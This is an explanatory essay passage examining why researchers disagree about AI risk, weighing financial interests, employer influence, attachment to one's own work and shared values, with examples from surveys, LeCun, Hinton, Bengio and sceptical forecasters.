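The simplest explanation for a disagreement is that someone is paid to take one side. Companies that sell AI benefit when customers and regulators believe it is safe. Critics of the September 2026 warnings described a commercial interest in people believing it is unsafe. Alignment researchers' jobs depend on there being a problem. Because financial interest could explain any opinion, it is a useful explanation only where it leads to a prediction that could turn out false.

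If working for companies that sell AI made researchers less worried about it, academics should be noticeably more worried than researchers in industry. In Field's survey they were only slightly more worried, while safety researchers were far more worried than either group. Academics have interests of their own, including grants, consulting work and pride in their field, so they could still share a bias with industry researchers. But working for a company seems to make much less difference than working on safety, even allowing for how few safety researchers answered.

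Another prediction is that people's views should follow their employers. LeCun's have hardly changed since 2019, even though he left Facebook to start AMI Labs. His new company would benefit if language models were a dead end, but he was saying they were before he founded it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, which suggests that his job had limited what he said more than what he believed. If other employees feel the same pressure, public statements will understate the worry inside companies, and anonymous surveys will be a better guide.

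Researchers also have a less obvious interest in thinking well of their own work. Bengio has said that researchers, himself included, find it hard to accept that something they built with good intentions might do enormous harm. This would make machine learning researchers slow to take the argument seriously even if they had no shares to lose. An alignment researcher who gave up another career to prevent a disaster may find it just as hard to accept that the disaster was never likely.

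Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, observes that the two camps remain divided even though both want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid catastrophe. Several of the sceptical forecasters found even their own low estimates of the risk alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance than to a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.
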